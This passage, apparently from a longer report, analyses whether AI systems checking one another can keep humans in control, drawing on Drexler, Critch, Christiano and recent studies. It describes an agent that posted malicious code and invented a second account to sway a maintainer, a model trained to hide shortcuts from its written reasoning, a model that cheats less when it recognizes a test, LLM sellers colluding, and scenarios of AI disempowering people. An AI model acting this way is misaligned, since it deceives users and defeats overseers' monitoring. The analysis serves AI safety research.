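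Checks can also fail without collusion if the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that ten AI systems inspect a piece of work and each has a 50% chance of catching a given fault. If their errors are independent, all ten miss the fault with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If instead 20% of faults fall into a blind spot that all ten share, and each system still catches half of the rest independently, the chance that all ten miss a fault rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 20%, and adding ninety more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly lower it.

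More than 99% of the faults that got past those ten checkers would lie in the blind spot. If developers then trained a new system to pass the same checks, they would reward faults that the checkers could not detect. This is how a test can make matters worse in Part II, even without any agreement between the system and its checkers.

Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But the larger and more accurate models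 had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying models from several suppliers may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reached a similar result by measuring how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies concern ordinary errors on tests, so they do not measure how often several models would miss a deliberate deception. They do show that having many models does not guarantee the diversity Drexler requires, so that diversity needs to be measured.

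Evidence on collusion comes mostly from simulated markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another directly. How much they colluded also depended on the model, on oversight and on urgent demands from authority figures. This fits Drexler's view that collusion depends on conditions that designers can change. But sellers who fix prices share a financial interest, while the critics in his design would have opposing interests.

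Drexler's argument from large numbers has a different weakness, which is that it assumes people can tell how many independent actors there are. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project while trying to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer resisted, the agent created what looked like another user, who argued that the request was reasonable, so the maintainer seemed to be getting a second opinion when both accounts belonged to the same system.

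### Signs that models learn what testers see

Developers have some direct evidence of how training against a check can affect that check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or other AI systems look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

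Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common during training, so the drop in mentions did not reflect better behaviour. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model learned to conceal something that lowered its score, but nothing in the result suggests influence-seeking. The result does support the narrower claim that training against a sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign and leave the behaviour.

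In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported in December that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks in tests. Part of the improvement may depend on whether a model treats a task as a test. In a short experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

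peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they come from a few days' work. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, much as a notice about cameras reminds shoppers of a rule. Either way, the rate that testers observe may not be the rate customers get. If several checkers rely on tests that a model can recognize, they share a blind spot.

### Christiano's view in 2026

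Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Field reported. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

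In an interview later that month, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These figures are one expert's judgement, and he gave them as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he accepts that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

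His lectures kept much of Part II. He described AI systems that notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. He also warned that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A world with many powers would have more such conflicts to exploit.

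His 2019 essay mostly described AI spread widely through the economy, but added that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. He now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If progress is that fast, the second scenario would apply, and the systems checking one another might all belong to one company and descend from the same model, which would make Drexler's condition of different histories especially hard to meet.

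## Competition that removes people from decisions

Checks on AI systems take time, and a company whose rivals skip them may conclude that it has to skip them too. Critch argued in 2021 that such pressure could remove people from control of the economy, no matter which companies gave in to it first. His argument uses the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a group process that tends to continue no matter which members carry out its steps.

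### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because people drift between the front, where they choose the route, and the back, where they follow. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend to leave. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar, in that correcting or shutting down one system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies work.

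He thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that pushes it back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does for room temperature. In a market, the loop is competition. Customers and investors leave a company that produces slowly, and a faster one takes over its business. A manager who refuses to automate therefore does little to stop automation, because a rival will automate instead.

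Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept of an agent-agnostic process, wrote in forum comments that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome of such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. An analyst would therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Gilbert thinks the most likely route to disaster is a market failure that may require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Some agent-agnostic processes could also protect people. Critch supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

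### The production web

Critch's main example begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies use it to build and sell software that advises managers, and the managers find that the software can manage their staff directly and settle disputes. Companies that automate their management negotiate faster and make more deals, so the others have to automate too or fall behind.

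The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin trading with one another. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member then develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

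For a while people benefit because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies have switched to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks, so auditors have no paper trail. Antitrust law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

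Critch retells the story with the order changed. In one version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries then loosen theirs. In the fastest version, automated organizations trading in a new digital currency spread through the economy within months and win people over with free houses. In every version, automation increases and human control shrinks, because whichever job people still do becomes the slow step and the next company to automate it gains an advantage.

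These stories show how the loop could work, but not how strong it is. A reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method. The reviewer argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Critch cites policy research that found historical cases in which competition raised safety standards, and he accepts that the effects of competition probably differ between industries.

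### Why Drexler expects leaders to keep control

Drexler is more hopeful in the section on competitive pressure in his 2019 report. He accepts that competition will drive people to hand over decisions that AI makes faster and better, such as "tactical" decisions in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where a short delay can mean losing. He argues that high-level strategy is different because the stakes are higher, the criteria are less clear and there is more time, so quality matters more than speed. Leaders can get that quality without giving up the decision, since a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options. Under time pressure, a leader could scan the options and make a gut choice.

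A strategy can also provide for fast responses. US planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate counterattack. Drexler thinks surprises that require a new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare. He expects senior leaders to keep their authority because giving up more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

This argument assumes that the most important decisions are few and can be separated from the quick ones. That assumption is false in the production web story. Nobody in the story decides to exclude people from the economy. Their exclusion results from many contracts, purchases and staffing changes, each of which looks tactical.

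How much human approval slows a company depends on how many decisions need it. Suppose a company makes 100 deals in sequence, each depending on the one before, and AI systems negotiate each deal in one minute. The series takes under two hours. If a person spends an hour approving each deal, it takes over 100 hours. If a person instead makes one hour-long strategic decision at the start, it takes under three. Drexler is therefore right that a single human choice delays a company little, but a long chain of approvals could lose it the business. Approval also adds proportionally more time as AI gets faster. An extra hour adds 10% to a ten-hour negotiation, but makes a one-minute negotiation take 61 times as long.

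Drexler's best answer is that people can set the policy and delegate its execution. He points out that a strategy approved by people can allow great flexibility, and that leaders can revise it as circumstances change. Companies already work this way when their boards approve a strategy and leave employees to sign most of the contracts.

The answer holds if the people who set a policy can tell how it is turning out and change it in time. At one deal a minute, a company that reviews its policy weekly makes about 10,000 deals between reviews. Those deals may commit it to debts, suppliers and buildings that it cannot easily give up, and the systems that made the deals may also write the reports the board reads. Competition also discourages frequent reviews, because a rival that reviews its policy monthly saves time. The leaders would keep the authority Drexler describes, but it would cover less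 and less of what their companies do.

Drexler accepts that leaders could lose their authority if more powerful people stopped trusting them. This often happens in business, where investors can replace a cautious board or move their money to a competitor, even if no AI system seeks power. His argument is stronger for heads of state, who have fewer rivals and face no takeover bids.

### A drift towards power without a will

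Elsewhere in his report, Drexler comes close to Critch's idea. He describes economy-wide "tropisms", borrowing the word for the way plants grow towards light. People keep software that provides a valuable service and scrap software that disrupts its own operation, so the software that remains tends to behave as if it valued self-preservation. AI systems acquire resources by selling services or by theft and fraud. Competition improves hardware and software, although each research task is limited. Drexler writes that entities in the global economy already pursue all these ends.

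Drexler warns against treating such a drift as the will of a superintelligence. That would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem, which may be a useful way to think about it but does not make the ecosystem an agent. He is more worried about autonomous corporations, and writes that if they applied a broad understanding of people to unconstrained profit maximization, this "could engender enormous risks".

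Tropisms and RAAPs are both tendencies of a whole system that no member has to intend, and Critch, like Drexler, does not treat his processes as agents. For Drexler this is reassuring, because a drift towards power is then no evidence of a hidden agent plotting against anyone. Critch argues that it also leaves nobody to negotiate with or switch off, and that if the control loop is strong, stopping one company leaves the outcome much the same.

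### Whether aligned companies would harm their owners

Christiano challenged the production web in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition would make companies automate, trade and invest as efficiently as possible. But he argued that a company whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could do all of this and still use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. An aligned chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must have misaligned AI systems, and that intent alignment would be enough to prevent this particular disaster.

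Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost a company very little. Suppose people on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one person reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The loss is even smaller in a simple model. If someone's wealth grows at a fraction *g* of the average rate, their share changes by a factor of 10,000^(*g* − 1) over that period. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, *g* is 0.95/0.99, and the share falls by about a third. But if waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate, *g* would be 0.5, and its share would fall to a hundredth of its original size. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether people mainly consume some of a company's wealth, which it can afford, or slow it down.

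Critch's reply concerned delay. He imagined a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to keep it in line with what the members want. The meetings make the company slow, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes that the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree, and he pointed out that small shortfalls can add up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the shortfalls along the way.)

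Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He is right about Critch's story, in which the companies end up killing their own shareholders. But the board in the story accepts a less well-aligned system under pressure from rivals, so competition would partly determine how much misalignment companies accept.

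In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Drexler questioned whether companies even now aim to benefit their shareholders. A company aims to raise the value of its shares, which can conflict with its shareholders' interests. It might raise that value by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by destroying a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI system could faithfully pursue the company's goal and still harm its shareholders.

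Carl Shulman expected governments to intervene. He argued that if the major powers had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn their leaders that the race was going to kill them along with everyone else. Governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and a handful of large economies could force a slowdown. He acknowledged that this might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers first. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control and so cause human extinction this century. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3% chance.

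A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which ends in a similar way but puts the fault in the AI systems. He assumed that alignment was harder than he expected and that society was more competent. The systems search for plans whose results people will approve of in hindsight. Some early systems run a Ponzi scheme or invent a factory's earnings, so people train later ones to avoid disapproval over longer periods. Others build and defend networks of sensors, but leave weaknesses that let invaders take over a city as long as the cameras keep showing that all is well. Christiano stressed that all of these systems are misaligned, and that none is trying to help people and failing because of the others.

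Rohin Shah compared the two stories and found that each depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, so greatly reducing either kind of failure would make both stories much less plausible. Critch agreed. His post had already recommended giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. The remaining disagreement was mostly about where additional researchers should work. Critch preferred bargaining and cooperation because he expected companies to work on alignment anyway. Christiano doubted that most of the technical work Critch had in mind would help much.

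### Losing influence by being less needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 research agenda, extended the argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, elections and laws may remain while the dependence on people that supported them disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil states do. Loss of human influence in one area also leads to losses in others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence the law. The process does not require a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that seeks power.

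Critics have responded, much as Christiano did to Critch, that if people have AI systems that are really on their side, they will ask for advice, and the systems will warn them that they are losing control. People would still formally control organizations, and could have AI representatives to look after their interests. Coordination might also become easier. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one whose overriding duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries.

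This reply is good for people who own shares or hold office, but weaker for people whose only bargaining power was their work. They could lose that power even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Good advice would tell them what was happening, but they might have little power left to stop it. Drexler's later essays leave much of this open. The essay *how and why to read drexler on ai* recommends engaging with his ideas, but finds that he has not explored enough how economic power will concentrate or how a world with very capable AI could fail.

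### Testing the pressure and weakening it

Software development offers an early test of whether people stop making decisions when AI takes over the work. One possible measure is the share of code changes that a person still directs or contributes to. If that share stayed high at companies where AI wrote most of the code, the result would fit Drexler's expectation that people can delegate a lot of work and still direct it, even in a very competitive industry.

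A high share of changes directed by people would be weaker evidence about control. A person may direct a change through careful redesign or a short typed instruction, and counting both alike would not show how well that person understood the result. A steady fall in the share would support Critch if rivals felt they had to match the fall and people found it harder to reverse the changes. Drexler's view could still hold after such a fall if people still chose which projects to start and which models to release.

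If competition is the control loop, competitors could try to weaken it by agreement. AI laboratories could, for example, agree on capability limits for their models and require each laboratory to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. In terms of Critch's example, this would change the whole group's plan. A laboratory could wait without losing its place, as long as its rivals waited too.

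Such limits would need a measure of ability. One candidate is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but a model can get better at practical tasks without predicting text any better. If laboratories could make their models more useful while staying under the limit, the race would continue. An agreement among competitors could also conflict with antitrust law, which Critch named as an obstacle to his imaginary boards. The limits would also apply to the laboratories that build models, while much of the pressure in the production web falls on the companies that use them. A company could still hand another decision to a model well below the limit because its rivals had already done so.
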